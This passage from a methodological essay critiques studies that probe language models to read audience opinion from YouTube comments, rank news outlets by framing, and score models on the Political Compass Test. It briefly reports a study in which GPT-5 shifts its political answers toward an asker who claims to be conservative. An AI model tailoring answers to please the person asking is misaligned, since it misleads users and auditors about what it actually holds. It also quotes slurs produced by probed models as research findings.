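Before fine-tuning, BERT completed "Hindus are [blank]" and "Muslims are [blank]" with mostly neutral words, such as "here" and "excluded". After fine-tuning on the national channels' comments, the top word was "fools" for both groups, at 15 per cent for Hindus and 11 per cent for Muslims, and "terrorists" came second for both at 7 per cent. Separate models for each religion produced nearly the same insults, so it is unlikely that the model had transferred words from one group to the other.

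A more mundane possibility is that people who quarrel online write "are fools" about all sorts of groups, and a model that has learned this habit will complete any such sentence with an insult. Templates such as "Journalists are [blank]" or "Indians are [blank]" would have served as a control, but the study reports no such control. The word "fools" also doesn't identify the speaker, since some of the people calling Hindus fools may be Hindus annoyed with how other Hindus vote.

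Palakodety and colleagues also took the two words on either side of each religious term and found a slur in 7.2 per cent of these snippets, against 4.4 per cent of random four-word snippets from comments that did not mention religion. This supports the idea that talk about religion was nastier than other talk. Their sentiment scores, which add up positive and negative values for individual words, are more mixed. On the national channels, 35 per cent of comments that mentioned religion scored as positive and 19 per cent as negative, compared with 28 and 6 per cent of the remaining comments. Insults topped the list for both groups even though positive comments outnumbered negative ones, possibly because people often use "Hindus are" to introduce an insult and express approval in other ways.

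### Six American audiences

The US study covered seven YouTube channels, including Donald Trump's own, with 14.6 million comments from 2.3 million users over 128 days. For the blanks, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues used the six news channels and only the comments on videos from 3 November 2020, election day, to 5 January 2021. "The biggest problem of America is [blank]" gave these results:

| Channel | Three most probable words |
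|---|---|
| MSNBC | trump, covid, unemployment |
| CNN | corruption, racism, trump |
| Fox News | socialism, corruption, communism |
| One America News | communism, corruption, socialism |
| Newsmax | communism, corruption, socialism |
| Blaze TV | corruption, poverty, socialism |

"Socialism" appears for all four conservative channels and for neither liberal one. "Covid" must come from the comments, because the disease did not exist when Google trained BERT in 2018. Even without probabilities, the table is good evidence that the comments under the two groups of channels differed.

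To find out whom commenters regarded as the winner of the election, the researchers used "Trump has [blank] the 2020 election" and the same sentence with Biden's name. They compared the probability of "won" in each:

Trump's share = P(won | Trump) / [ P(won | Trump) + P(won | Biden) ]

The shares for Trump and Biden add up to one, so each gets one half if "won" is equally probable after both names. Trump's share was lowest for MSNBC, followed by CNN, Fox News, One America News, Blaze TV, and Newsmax. The study does not give the values, so it's unclear whether Trump's share exceeded one half for any outlet.

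Trump's share can rise even if nobody writes that he won. Suppose "won" has a probability of 0.2 after Trump's name and 0.4 after Biden's, which makes Trump's share one third. If commenters then start writing "Biden has stolen the 2020 election", the probability of "won" after Biden's name may fall to 0.2 as "stolen" becomes more likely, which would raise Trump's share to one half. Such a rise would fit the researchers' interpretation of a high share as doubt about the legitimacy of the result, but it would not justify reporting that half of the audience thought Trump had won.

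As a check, they used textual entailment, which means deciding whether one text implies another. They drew 5,000 random comments per channel and had an existing model estimate how many implied "I prefer Trump as my president" and how many implied the same about Biden. Each row in the table below runs from the least to the most favourable to Trump.

| Measure | Order of the channels |
|---|---|
| Trump's share of "won" | MSNBC, CNN, Fox News, One America News, Blaze TV, Newsmax |
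| Comments preferring Trump | MSNBC, CNN, Fox News, One America News, Newsmax, Blaze TV |
| Comments preferring Biden (most to fewest) | CNN, MSNBC, Newsmax, Fox News, One America News, Blaze TV |

Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, from -1 for reversed to 1 for identical. Six channels form 15 pairs. The share of "won" and the preference for Trump put 14 pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, so tau is (14 - 1) / 15, or 0.87. The share of "won" and the preference for Biden agree on 11 pairs and disagree on four, so tau is 0.47. All three measures separate MSNBC and CNN from the conservative channels. The order within the conservative group varies between measures, with Newsmax going from the most favourable to Trump to the least.

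Some disagreement is expected, since a person can prefer Trump and still accept that Biden won. But both methods use the same comments, so their agreement cannot show whether those comments represent anyone beyond the people who wrote them.

### Deleting every "not"

Both teams deleted comments with negations because BERT handles "not" poorly, but this also removes comments that object to an insult. If five commenters write "Muslims are terrorists" and five write "Muslims are not terrorists", only the first five comments remain in the training text, and the audience appears to agree when it was evenly split.

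The loss may be worse in the American study, which was about denial of the election result. The rule deletes "Biden has not won", one of the plainest ways to reject the result, but keeps "Trump has won". A channel whose commenters mostly deny Biden's victory therefore loses more of the relevant evidence than one whose commenters mostly assert that Trump won.

The deletion also misses some negations. The Indian study's list has 22 entries, including "not", "don't" and "isn't", but it lacks "never", "aren't" and "hasn't". "Muslims aren't terrorists" would stay in the data, as would a comment that spells "don't" as "dont". That spelling is likely to be common, since about a third of the attempts at "liar" in the comments were spelled "lier". The study also deletes whole comments, so praise for Modi in a long comment is lost if the comment adds "I don't trust the polls". The remaining comments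 probably lean towards short, blunt remarks.

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues report only the results after the deletion, so readers can't tell how much it changed the ranking of the channels. Palakodety and colleagues did compare their religion results before and after the deletion.

### Who writes the comments

Few views lead to a comment. For *Cross-Partisan Discussions on YouTube*, Wu and Resnick (2021) collected 133.8 million comments on US political videos from the first eight months of 2020. The videos had 18.7 billion views, or about 140 per comment. Right-leaning videos drew one comment per 98 views and left-leaning videos one per 169, so the share of viewers who comment may differ between the two sides.

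Many commenters oppose the politics of the channel they write under. Wu and Resnick estimated each user's politics from that user's comments and found that conservatives wrote 26.3 per cent of the comments on left-leaning videos. Among users with at least ten comments, 69.3 per cent had commented on both left- and right-leaning videos. If the months after the election were similar, the models for MSNBC and CNN were trained on comments from many Trump supporters. This mixing would tend to make the channels look more alike, so the difference between their commenters' "biggest problems" may understate the difference between liberals and conservatives.

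People can also move from one audience to another. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues identified 69,766 active users who commented on both Fox News and Newsmax. The share of these users' comments posted on Fox News fell from 91 per cent before the election to 57 per cent afterwards. The predictions of a model trained on Fox News comments could therefore change between the two periods because angry viewers had left, even if nobody had changed their mind.

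A channel's own words can differ sharply from its commenters', so the "socialism" result is not good evidence of how Fox News covers politics. Once the Associated Press had called the election, 29.1 per cent of the Fox News videos that mentioned Biden called him "President-elect", about the same as MSNBC's 28.8 per cent and far above One America News's 2.7 per cent. Yet the "biggest problem" lists for Fox News and One America News comments have the same three words. On Fox News videos, the average share of dislikes among all likes and dislikes rose from 18 per cent before the election to 28 per cent after it, so some viewers evidently disapproved of what they saw.

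In India, language further limits whose views appear in English comments. Newslaundry's *‘Income inequality’, ‘exclusive club’ and all the math* (2023) reports that just over 10 per cent of Indians said in the 2011 census that they spoke some English, and that a later survey found 41 per cent of the rich could speak it but less than 2 per cent of the poor. *Indianisation of English as a Language* (Vishal, 2025) cites a 2019 survey that put the share of speakers at about 6 per cent, concentrated in cities and among the elite. Lokniti's interviews after the vote, as The Hindu reported, found stronger support for Modi among graduates and the young, while Stokes and colleagues found that Gandhi was more popular in the countryside and among people with little schooling. A sample of English comments would therefore probably overstate Modi's lead even if every commenter were sincere and the model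 perfect.

Frequent commenters add to the distortion. The Indian collection averaged about four comments per user. Palakodety and colleagues repeated all their analyses with one randomly chosen comment per user and described the results as "qualitatively similar", without giving the numbers. A few enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have produced Modi's lead by themselves. The check doesn't correct for people with several accounts, as the researchers acknowledged, and it can't add the views of people who never comment. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, whose collection averaged more than six comments per user, report no such check.

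### Quotation and sarcasm

Even a sincere and representative group of commenters would quote and mock the other side. For example, the American study counted uses of "stop the steal", the slogan of those who believed that Democrats had stolen the election. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues assumed that a commenter who used it very probably shared the belief. They ranked three-word phrases by how often they appeared in each channel's comments, using equal amounts of text. The slogan ranked 63rd for Newsmax and 75th for One America News, as one would expect, but it ranked higher for CNN (111th, level with the conservative Blaze TV) and MSNBC (123rd) than for Fox News (134th).

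Commenters who used the slogan "stop the steal" did not necessarily believe it. If they all had, MSNBC's commenters would have doubted the election more than Fox News's did, which contradicts every other result in the study. Some of the MSNBC commenters who used it were probably conservative visitors, and others were probably ridiculing it. A masked language model learns from all these comments alike. Even when a laughing remark follows "stop the steal", the model learns to expect "steal" after "stop the". The researchers read 100 passages from the channels' videos to check that speakers who said "President-elect Biden" meant it, but they relied on intuition for the slogan in the comments, where irony is much more common.

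## Can a probe rank news outlets by how they frame issues?

News articles avoid some of the problems of comments. A researcher can collect most of what an outlet publishes on a topic, so the sample does not depend on who chose to comment, and the outlet is responsible for everything it prints, including its choice of quotations. *Measuring Media Bias via Masked Language Modeling* (Guo, Ma and Vosoughi, 2022) fine-tuned models on the articles of ten US outlets and measured how much the models' predictions differed. It reported that this method captured the outlets' relative bias "with high reliability" on five politically polarised topics.

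In a longer paper, *Capturing Topic Framing via Masked Language Modeling*, Guo and colleagues tested more versions of the method and renamed what they were measuring from "media bias" to "differential framing". Both papers start from the intuition that differences in framing show in an outlet's tone and word choice. That is plausible, but the method infers framing from word choice, which other things also affect. For example, one newspaper may write "Mr." before surnames, while another ends every article with the same line about its newsletter. A model fine-tuned on their articles learns these habits along with any framing.

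### From paragraphs to a ranking

The longer paper used 531,398 paragraphs, an average of about 10,600 per outlet and topic, although the number varied by outlet. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a base model for each outlet. The copies start out identical and receive the same templates, so differences in their predictions should come from the outlets' text, apart from chance effects in training.

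The researchers wrote some templates by hand. These can target a topic directly, but their wording may favour one answer. Their alternative, "bigram outer" masking, builds templates from bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words, in the articles. According to *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (Wald and Pfahler, 2023), the procedure uses every bigram that occurs in the text of all ten outlets and hides the word before or after it. If "tax repeal" is one of these bigrams, the templates are "[blank] tax repeal" and "tax repeal [blank]". One outlet's model might fill the first blank with "estate" and another's with "death", the name that opponents of the tax prefer.

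Using only bigrams that every outlet prints removes the researcher's wording but introduces another kind of selection. If one outlet never prints "death tax", the list excludes that bigram, even though it might separate the outlets better than any phrase they share. "Death" can then enter the comparison only as a model's prediction for a masked word next to another bigram. Unless the researchers filter the list, it will also include pairs such as "of the", which have little to do with politics.

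Guo and colleagues normalised each model's probabilities by those of the base model or the model trained on all outlets, then calculated the cosine distance between every two outlets. Ten outlets give 45 distances. Each outlet's similarity ranking lists the other nine from nearest to farthest.

A similarity ranking has no left, right or neutral point. If outlets B and C are equally far from A, they may be on opposite sides of it or on the same side. The method can therefore help find outlets that write about a topic in similar ways, but it cannot identify the most biased one.

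In the earlier paper, models fine-tuned on one topic could be applied to the other topics "with little drop in performance". This is useful when an outlet has published little on a subject. But a model fine-tuned only on, say, an outlet's climate coverage has seen almost nothing of how that outlet frames taxes. If it still ranks the outlets well on taxes, it must have learned something more general, perhaps a partisan vocabulary that runs through all of the outlet's coverage, or its house style.

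### How good is a tau of 0.43?

Guo and colleagues compared their similarity rankings with rankings from human judgements, using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau converts directly into p, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order:

p = (1 + tau) / 2

A tau of zero means that half of the pairs are in the same order, as random guessing would produce on average. The table gives the main results in both forms.

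| Comparison | Normalisation | Mean tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and student ratings | None | 0.22 | 61% |
| Probe and student ratings | Either kind | 0.42 to 0.44 | 71 to 72% |
| Probe and Pew or AllSides | None | 0.06 to 0.08 | 53 to 54% |
| Probe and Pew or AllSides | With | About 0.2 | About 60% |
| Pew and AllSides | Not applicable | About 0.5 | About 75% |

The student ratings cover five of the outlets. For each one, ranking the other four by their similarity to it involves ordering six pairs. The probe put an average of 2.3 pairs in the wrong order without normalisation and 1.7 with it. Random guessing would get three wrong on average.

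A single ranking of four outlets is very weak evidence. They can be ordered in 24 ways, and nine of these have a tau of at least 0.33 with any given reference ranking, so a random order would reach that level 37.5 per cent of the time. Averaging over several outlets and topics reduces the effect of chance, but by less than the number of rankings suggests. Five outlets produce five rankings and 30 pairwise comparisons per topic, but all 30 depend on the same ten distances, and one poorly trained model makes four of those distances wrong.

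Even if the average of 0.43 were sound, it would be weak evidence for a claim about particular outlets. When the probe places outlet B closer to A than to C, a reader should expect the students to disagree with that ordering more than a quarter of the time.

### Five students

Five students supplied the ratings. Averaging their answers reduces the effect of one careless or eccentric rater, but not of views that all five share. Students at one university may be similar in age, education and politics, and may perceive framing differently from a retired subscriber to one of the outlets. The results show only how well the method agrees with these five people, and a different panel might have favoured another version of it.

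Guo and colleagues also compared the versions on the final test data, so chance has probably inflated the best score somewhat. If ten versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score would on average be almost 0.08 above the true level. They could have avoided this by choosing a version on four topics, testing it on the fifth, and repeating the procedure with each topic left out in turn.

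The paper uses a single random seed, the number that determines random choices in training, such as which words to hide. A different seed would produce slightly different models and distances, and might change the order of outlets that are close together. The word "reliability" in the abstract normally means that a measurement gives the same result when repeated, which a single run cannot show. Training two models on the same outlet with different seeds would show how large a distance can arise without any difference in framing. A distance between two outlets would have to be larger than that to mean much.

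It is also unclear whether one set of results came from templates phrased as questions or as statements. The text describes the templates as interrogative, but the figures in the table match those that an appendix gives for declarative templates. This may be only a labelling error, but it matters to anyone repeating the experiment because a masked language model may well fill a blank differently in a question than in a statement.

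### A classifier that does nearly as well

Guo and colleagues compared their fill-in-the-blank method with simpler ones, including a source classifier, which learns to recognise the outlet a text came from. Outlets that are hard to tell apart must write alike, so the classifier can be used to measure similarity. Its tau with the human ratings was 0.49, compared with 0.53 for the fill-in-the-blank method using BERT-cased, the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters. This means the two methods ordered 74.5 and 76.5 per cent of pairs, respectively, the same way as the human ratings.

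That narrow lead amounts to about three of 150 pairwise comparisons, if the ratings covered all five outlets on all five topics. A little luck in choosing the version or the seed could account for it.

The classifier's score also casts some doubt on whether the ratings test framing. The classifier isn't asked about a topic, and it learns to use anything that identifies an outlet, including courtesy titles and newsletter lines. If it agrees with the students almost as well as the probe does, outlets with similar politics may also have similar styles, so any measure of resemblance would roughly recover the students' rankings. The students may also have responded to overall resemblance more than to framing. In either case, agreement with the ratings is weak evidence that the probe has isolated framing. A better test would remove the stylistic clues from the articles and check whether the classifier's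 agreement with the ratings fell while the probe's stayed about the same.

Usefully, the probe's output includes readable words, so a researcher who finds two outlets far apart can check which words separate them. If these are "Mr." and "Ms.", the distance reflects style.

### Why do Pew and AllSides agree so little with the probe?

The other reference rankings came from Pew, which places news outlets by the politics of their audiences, and AllSides, which rates the political leaning of the outlets themselves. Neither ranking directly measures how an outlet frames a particular topic, and both are open to dispute as standards.

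Since Pew and AllSides agree with each other at only about 0.5, no ranking can match both perfectly. But this disagreement explains only a small part of the probe's low score. Suppose Pew and AllSides put 75 per cent of pairs in the same order, and the probe matches them on a share q of these. On each of the remaining pairs, the probe must match one of them and contradict the other, so these pairs add half of 25 per cent to its average agreement:

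average agreement = 0.75q + 0.125

A probe that was right on every undisputed pair would reach 87.5 per cent, a tau of 0.75. The actual figure of about 60 per cent implies that where Pew and AllSides agree on which of two outlets is closer to a third, the probe agrees with them only about 63 per cent of the time (q = 0.63). This calculation is approximate because it ignores ties, which are common with AllSides' five categories.

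A better explanation may be that the two rankings measure something other than framing. Both place outlets on a single line from left to right, but framing can vary in many ways. For example, two outlets on opposite sides of a tax debate may both present it as a moral struggle, while a business newspaper on either side treats it as a question of growth. A good measure of framing might place the first two outlets close together and so disagree with AllSides for good reason. But if this explanation is right, the positive tau of 0.2 isn't strong support for the probe either.

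A much simpler method comes closer to the AllSides ratings. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) describes a method that counts terms one party uses far more than the other in the US Congress. To check the method, the author applied it to a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. Each outlet's score for a given year shows whether the frequencies of these terms are closer to those in Democrats' speeches or Republicans' speeches. The scores correlated at 0.80 with the AllSides ratings.

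If both sets of scores followed a joint normal distribution, this correlation of 0.80 would correspond to a tau of (2/π) arcsin(0.80), or 0.59, meaning that the two sets would put about 80 per cent of pairs of outlets in the same order. Comparing this with the probe's 60 per cent still isn't fair, because the term count measures exactly the left-right difference that AllSides rates, and a set of 48 outlets may include more clear-cut cases than a set of ten. Still, anyone who only wants to know where an outlet stands between the parties has little reason to fine-tune a language model for each one.

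### Scores of exactly 0.24

Several versions without normalisation have a tau of exactly 0.24 with the human ratings, with no spread. Different templates should produce at least slightly different distances, and some of these differences should change the rankings. The identical scores suggest that the rankings did not change, and that something other than the answers to the templates determined them.

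One possible cause is that a few common words dominate the vectors, as in Section 2's example. If the models all give those words nearly the same probabilities, the distances become tiny, and accidental features such as the order of outlets in a file or the amount of training text may determine the ranking. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, and there may be another explanation. If it is right, a ranking with no information about framing scores 0.24 on this test, not zero.

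That is possible because zero is only the average over all random rankings. A single ranking compared with a fixed set of ratings can have a tau well above or below zero by chance, especially with only five outlets. The mean of 0.22 without normalisation, which seems to show modest success, would then be no better than an uninformative ranking's score. Normalisation would raise the share of correctly ordered pairs to 71 or 72 per cent from a starting point of 62 per cent, rather than 50 per cent.

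A simple test could show what tau to expect by chance. Five outlets can be matched with five names in 120 ways. A researcher could keep the probe's distances fixed, assign the names in each of these ways, and calculate tau with the ratings each time. The distances contain real information about the outlets if the correct assignment scores higher than nearly all the others, but they may not if a quarter of the assignments produce a tau of 0.43.

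The evidence supports normalisation more strongly than it supports the rankings themselves. Dividing by either reference model improved agreement with the student ratings by about the same amount, and agreement with Pew and AllSides also rose, from nearly zero to about 0.2. Chance in the choice of five students can't explain this second improvement, because the students had no part in the Pew and AllSides rankings. These results suggest that raw probabilities are a poor basis for comparing outlets in this way, and that normalised ones contain some information about which outlets resemble each other. It remains unclear whether that information concerns framing, general politics or style.

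### Later versions of the idea

No other team appears to have repeated the ranking of the ten outlets, but researchers have used similar methods for other purposes. Haak and Schaer (2023), in *Qbias*, compared the political left and right instead of individual outlets. They collected 21,747 articles from AllSides, of which 10,273 were labeled "left" and 7,222 "right". They then fine-tuned pairs of models based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, training one model in each pair on articles from the left and the other on articles from the right. Given "Donald Trump is a", a model trained on headlines from the right predicted "hero", while its counterpart trained on headlines from the left predicted "fraud".

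Pooling many outlets on each side reduces the influence of any one outlet's house style. It also lets researchers test directly which part of an article contains the difference between the sides. Haak and Schaer trained some pairs of left and right models on headlines, some on article text and some on both, using four training procedures for each. They hid one word in each of 100 search queries and compared the two models' ten most probable answers using rank-biased overlap. This measure is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common, and gives more weight to the top of the list. Two experts also judged the models' answers to ten provocative sentence openings, such as "Covid Vaccines should be".

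| Training text | Overlap between left and right | Answers judged politically biased |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.54 to 0.58 | 33 to 50% |
| Article text | 0.72 to 0.77 | 14 to 28% |
| Both | 0.68 to 0.77 | 10 to 23% |

The models trained on headlines differed most. Haak and Schaer suspected that quotations were the reason, since articles often quote people the writer disagrees with. If so, the same noise probably affected the outlet rankings, which used paragraphs.

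But headlines also contain much less text, and two models trained on little text may differ more by chance. Training two models on random halves of the left's headlines would show how much overlap to expect between models trained on the same side. The experts' judgements are harder to explain by chance, because random differences between models should not produce so many answers that take a political side. The two experts agreed closely on which answers were biased, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means complete agreement.

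Wald and Pfahler cited the outlet study as the work closest to their own, but they had models write full replies rather than fill in one word. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a left-to-right model with 1.3 billion parameters, on posts from six online communities, including forums about cryptocurrency, Covid-19 and religion. Each model replied to prompts about social groups, and existing classifiers scored the replies for sentiment and toxicity. This avoids the limit of one token per blank, but it makes the results depend on the classifiers, and the paper gives examples of their limitations.

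They mostly avoided comparing one community's scores directly with another's, because some forums are harsher than others about everything. Instead, they measured the gap between a model's treatment of two groups and compared that gap across communities. The same approach could help with news outlets. If a newspaper writes harshly about all politicians, its model will be far from a polite newspaper's model even if both papers treat the parties equally. Comparing each outlet's treatment of Republicans with its treatment of Democrats would remove much of this difference in tone. It would also show which party an outlet treats more harshly, which a cosine distance does not.

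Newer comparisons of outlets have large language models label the coverage directly. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026), in *The Media Bias Detector*, used such models to annotate features such as political lean in news collected in near real time. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) applies a similar approach to television. It had five language models label the same 10,000 episodes with the same prompt to check their agreement, a check the outlet-ranking study lacked for its human ratings. The models largely agreed, although models trained on similar text may also share mistakes. All of them rated Fox News as more conservative than MSNBC was liberal. Their labels also showed that MSNBC and CNN emphasised criticising Republican positions more than supporting Democratic ones, while Fox News mainly supported its own side. A cosine distance between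 the outlets could be large in both cases and would not distinguish praise for one party from attacks on the other.

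## Can a probe reveal the political leaning of a model itself?

Feng and colleagues asked whether a language model itself leans politically to one side and whether that leaning affects the tools developers build on it. They gave the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire written for people, to 14 language models, including BERT and RoBERTa.

According to its website, the Political Compass test began in 2001 because a single left-right scale suits economic views but not social attitudes. Respondents read 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", and answer "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". Weighted sums of the answers give an economic score from -10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from -10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

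### From a blank to an answer

For masked models, Feng and colleagues put each statement into the template "Please respond to the following statement: [statement] I [blank] with this statement." They then applied the word-list rule from Section 2 to the ten most probable words for the blank. One list had 24 agreeing words, such as "agree", "support" and "endorse", and the other had 22 disagreeing words, such as "disagree", "oppose" and "rejected". The list with the larger total probability determined the answer, which counted as strong if the lead was more than 0.3 after normalising.

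Few of the listed words fit the template. Hardly anyone writes "I endorse with this statement" or "I oppose with this statement", so the score mostly compares "agree" with "disagree".

The cut-offs can also turn small differences into large ones. If normalising makes the two totals add up to one, 51 to 49 and 64 to 36 both count as plain agreement, but 65 to 35 counts as strong agreement. Because of the top-ten limit, the probe can also record strong agreement when "disagree" only just misses the list.

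### How far from the centre?

The 14 models fell in all four quadrants of the political compass. BERT and its relatives were generally more socially conservative than the GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggested that this reflects the books in BERT's training text, since modern Web text tends to be more liberal than older books. But they measured the two groups differently. The GPT models wrote replies, and a separate classifier judged whether each reply agreed with the statement. The gap between BERT and GPT may therefore come partly from the difference in method.

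Whether a score is far from the centre depends on what a model would score if it ignored the statements. The test's scoring formula is secret, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitted a formula that reproduced the scores almost exactly. Under this formula, the scores of random answers have a standard deviation of about 2.0 on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. If these scores are roughly normally distributed, their average distances from zero are 1.6 and 1.0.

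| Average distance from zero | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 models | 0.87 | 2.97 |
| Random answers | About 1.6 | About 1.0 |
| The same strong answer to every statement | 0.0 | 4.4 |

On the economic axis, the models were closer to the centre than random answers would typically be, so their distance from the centre is not evidence of a leaning. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the social scores. But a respondent with no political views who gave the same strong answer to every statement would get a more extreme social score than the average model.

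### A habit of agreeing

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10 per cent for its size in human surveys. Questionnaire designers can limit its effect by making agreement count towards each side equally often. Debevc and colleagues found that the Political Compass splits its 18 economic statements nine to nine, but its 43 social statements 31 to 12.

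Agreeing with a statement such as "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers" is the conservative answer. If most of the 31 statements are like this, a model that always gives "agree" a higher probability than "disagree" will score as socially conservative and economically centrist, which is roughly how BERT and related models scored.

*How Gender Interacts with Political Values* (Al Ali and Libovický, 2024) found such a tendency in masked models for Czech. It used templates meaning "She said that she agrees that" and "She said that she disagrees that", with male versions of each, and masked the verb. One model, RobeCzech, gave "agrees" the higher probability for most statements. Statements that made "agrees" more probable also tended to make "disagrees" more probable, with correlations of 0.71 for the female sentences and 0.63 for the male ones, so a high probability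 for "agrees" alone is weak evidence about the statement's content.

To correct for this, they ran 100 politically neutral statements through each model and fitted a line:

ln P(agree) = a × ln P(disagree) + error

For a political statement, the error measures how much more probable "agree" is than the neutral statements would lead one to expect. Dividing it by σ, the standard deviation of the errors for neutral statements, and applying the normal distribution function Φ gives a calibrated probability of agreement:

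P(agreement) = Φ(error / σ)

Suppose a is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, and a political statement has a log probability of -3.8 for "agree" and -4.0 for "disagree". Feng and colleagues' rule would record agreement. But the line predicts -3.6 for "agree", so the error is -0.2 and the calibrated probability of agreement is Φ(-0.4), or 0.34, which changes the result to disagreement.

### Do the answers fit together?

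A person who favours economic equality will usually give similar answers to several statements about it. Al Ali and Libovický looked for this kind of consistency in six masked models, using 34 statements from a Czech survey that covered four political values. The calibrated ratings for statements about the same value varied widely, in several cases spreading evenly across the whole scale, so an average near the midpoint did not mean that a model's answers were moderate. The researchers concluded that models of BERT's size show no systematic alignment with political values and that their biases come from "superficial imitation of training data patterns".

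The result shows that a pair of compass scores is not enough to establish a political position, because any set of 62 answers produces such a pair. It doesn't prove that RoBERTa's answers are equally scattered, because Feng and colleagues used different models, a different language and a different template.

Debevc and colleagues ran a similar check on eight newer text-generating models. They calculated the share of answers that leaned libertarian-left, the direction in which other studies had placed most such models. Random answers would give a share of about 0.50. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, scored exactly 0.50 on both axes, so it landed near the centre because its answers had no consistent direction. A model from the same family with 27 billion parameters scored 0.71 on the economic axis and 0.70 on the social one. The larger models' answers were therefore somewhat consistent,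 which makes it more reasonable to say that those models have a leaning.

A model's measured leaning can depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six text-generating models the same statements with different introductions. On a scale from -2 (left) to 2 (right), GPT-5 averaged about -1.07 with no introduction and 0.47 when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. BERT, which wasn't trained to please users, probably doesn't adjust this way. But it isn't clear whose opinion its answer would express, because the "I" in the template could be any writer. The model estimates which word such a writer would use before "with this statement".

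### The questionnaire and its critics

Feng and colleagues acknowledged that critics have called the test's scoring unclear, its statements vague and its design biased towards libertarian results, and that its topics come mainly from Western politics. Debevc and colleagues add that its makers do not appear to have revised it substantially since 2001, so it omits newer disputes and includes some that may have faded. They also found that one statement, about restricting multinationals to prevent monopolies, has no effect on either score. There is also no reason to assume that an average voter in any country would score zero on both axes.

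Reconstructions of the formula differ slightly. Debevc and colleagues count 18 economic and 43 social statements, while Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used a version with 17 and 45 in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*. Because the formula is secret, researchers who use it have to reconstruct it before they can work out what a score means.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given the test to language models. Only three had checked robustness beyond repeating the same prompt. One of these was Feng and colleagues' study, which found that the models' answers were moderately stable when the prompt or the statement was reworded. However, all seven prompts it lists for this check end with "Your response:", a format for models that write replies, so they don't test the masked template. In Röttger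 and colleagues' own experiments with two text-generating models, rewording the prompt moved scores by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the compass.

Ten of the 12 studies also used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four answers. Without such prompts, all ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested often failed to choose, usually replying instead that they could not express an opinion. The researchers argued that an answer a model has to be forced to give is a poor basis for conclusions about its values. The BERT probe's scoring rule also forces a choice, because it has no category for "neither" and counts even a tiny lead for one list as an answer. Röttger and colleagues recommended making claims about how a model behaves in a particular use rather than about its values in general.

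### What partisan text changed

Feng and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from changing the training text and observing how the scores change. They assembled six collections of text, three from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets and three from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning Reddit forums. After filtering out likely hate speech, they trained copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2 further on each collection.

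Left-leaning text generally moved the scores left or in a liberal direction, and right-leaning text moved them the other way. By far the clearest case was RoBERTa trained on left-leaning Reddit posts, whose social score went from 2.97 to -3.03. Most other shifts were relatively small. For RoBERTa, the average changes were:

| Training text | Social score | Economic score |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |
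| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |

In Debevc and colleagues' formula, changing the answer to one social statement from one extreme to the other changes the score by 0.47 on average. The shift of 6.00 therefore equals about 13 such reversals, too many to dismiss as a few odd answers. The average social change for news, 0.64, equals fewer than two reversals.

The Reddit average of 1.60 is puzzling. If it covers the three Reddit collections, the shift of 6.00 would bring it to 2.00 even if the other two had no effect. The average could be 1.60 if shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out, but then it wouldn't measure how strongly Reddit text affects the model, and the comparison with news would be hard to interpret.

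Feng and colleagues also divided each collection at 20 January 2017, when Trump first took office. In most cases, training on the later text left the model further from the centre, which they linked to growing polarisation. But the later Reddit collections were larger, and the left-leaning one had more than twice as many posts as its earlier counterpart. The amount of text could explain some of the difference, but in a separate experiment, training RoBERTa for longer and on more partisan text did not push its scores to the extremes.

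### Can a shift mean more than a position?

The change in a model's score can be informative even when its starting score is not. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high still measures changes in weight correctly. Similarly, if RoBERTa's tendency to agree adds the same amount to its social score before and after training, subtracting one score from the other removes that amount.

The main objection is that any further training may move the scores. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four text-generating models on political and neutral data sets for four tasks, such as summarising and answering questions. Across the 16 combinations of model and task, each scored on two axes, neutral text produced a significant shift in 26 of the 32 cases and political text in 24. The prompt's wording also had strong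 effects, while settings that control how the model picks its words had hardly any. The researchers pointed out that people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so the test may not measure in models what it measures in people.

This result makes the shift from 2.97 to -3.03 less persuasive on its own, because some of it may come from further training of any kind. But Kamal and colleagues compared political with neutral text, not left with right. If training on any Reddit text has a common effect, both partisan versions of RoBERTa should show it:

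score after left text = base score + effect of any Reddit text + effect of left content

score after right text = base score + effect of any Reddit text + effect of right content

Subtracting one score from the other removes the base score and the common effect, leaving the difference between left and right content plus chance effects of training. This comparison is the best use of Feng and colleagues' design. In general, left-leaning text moved scores left and right-leaning text moved them right, which supports their claim that models absorb something partisan from their training text.

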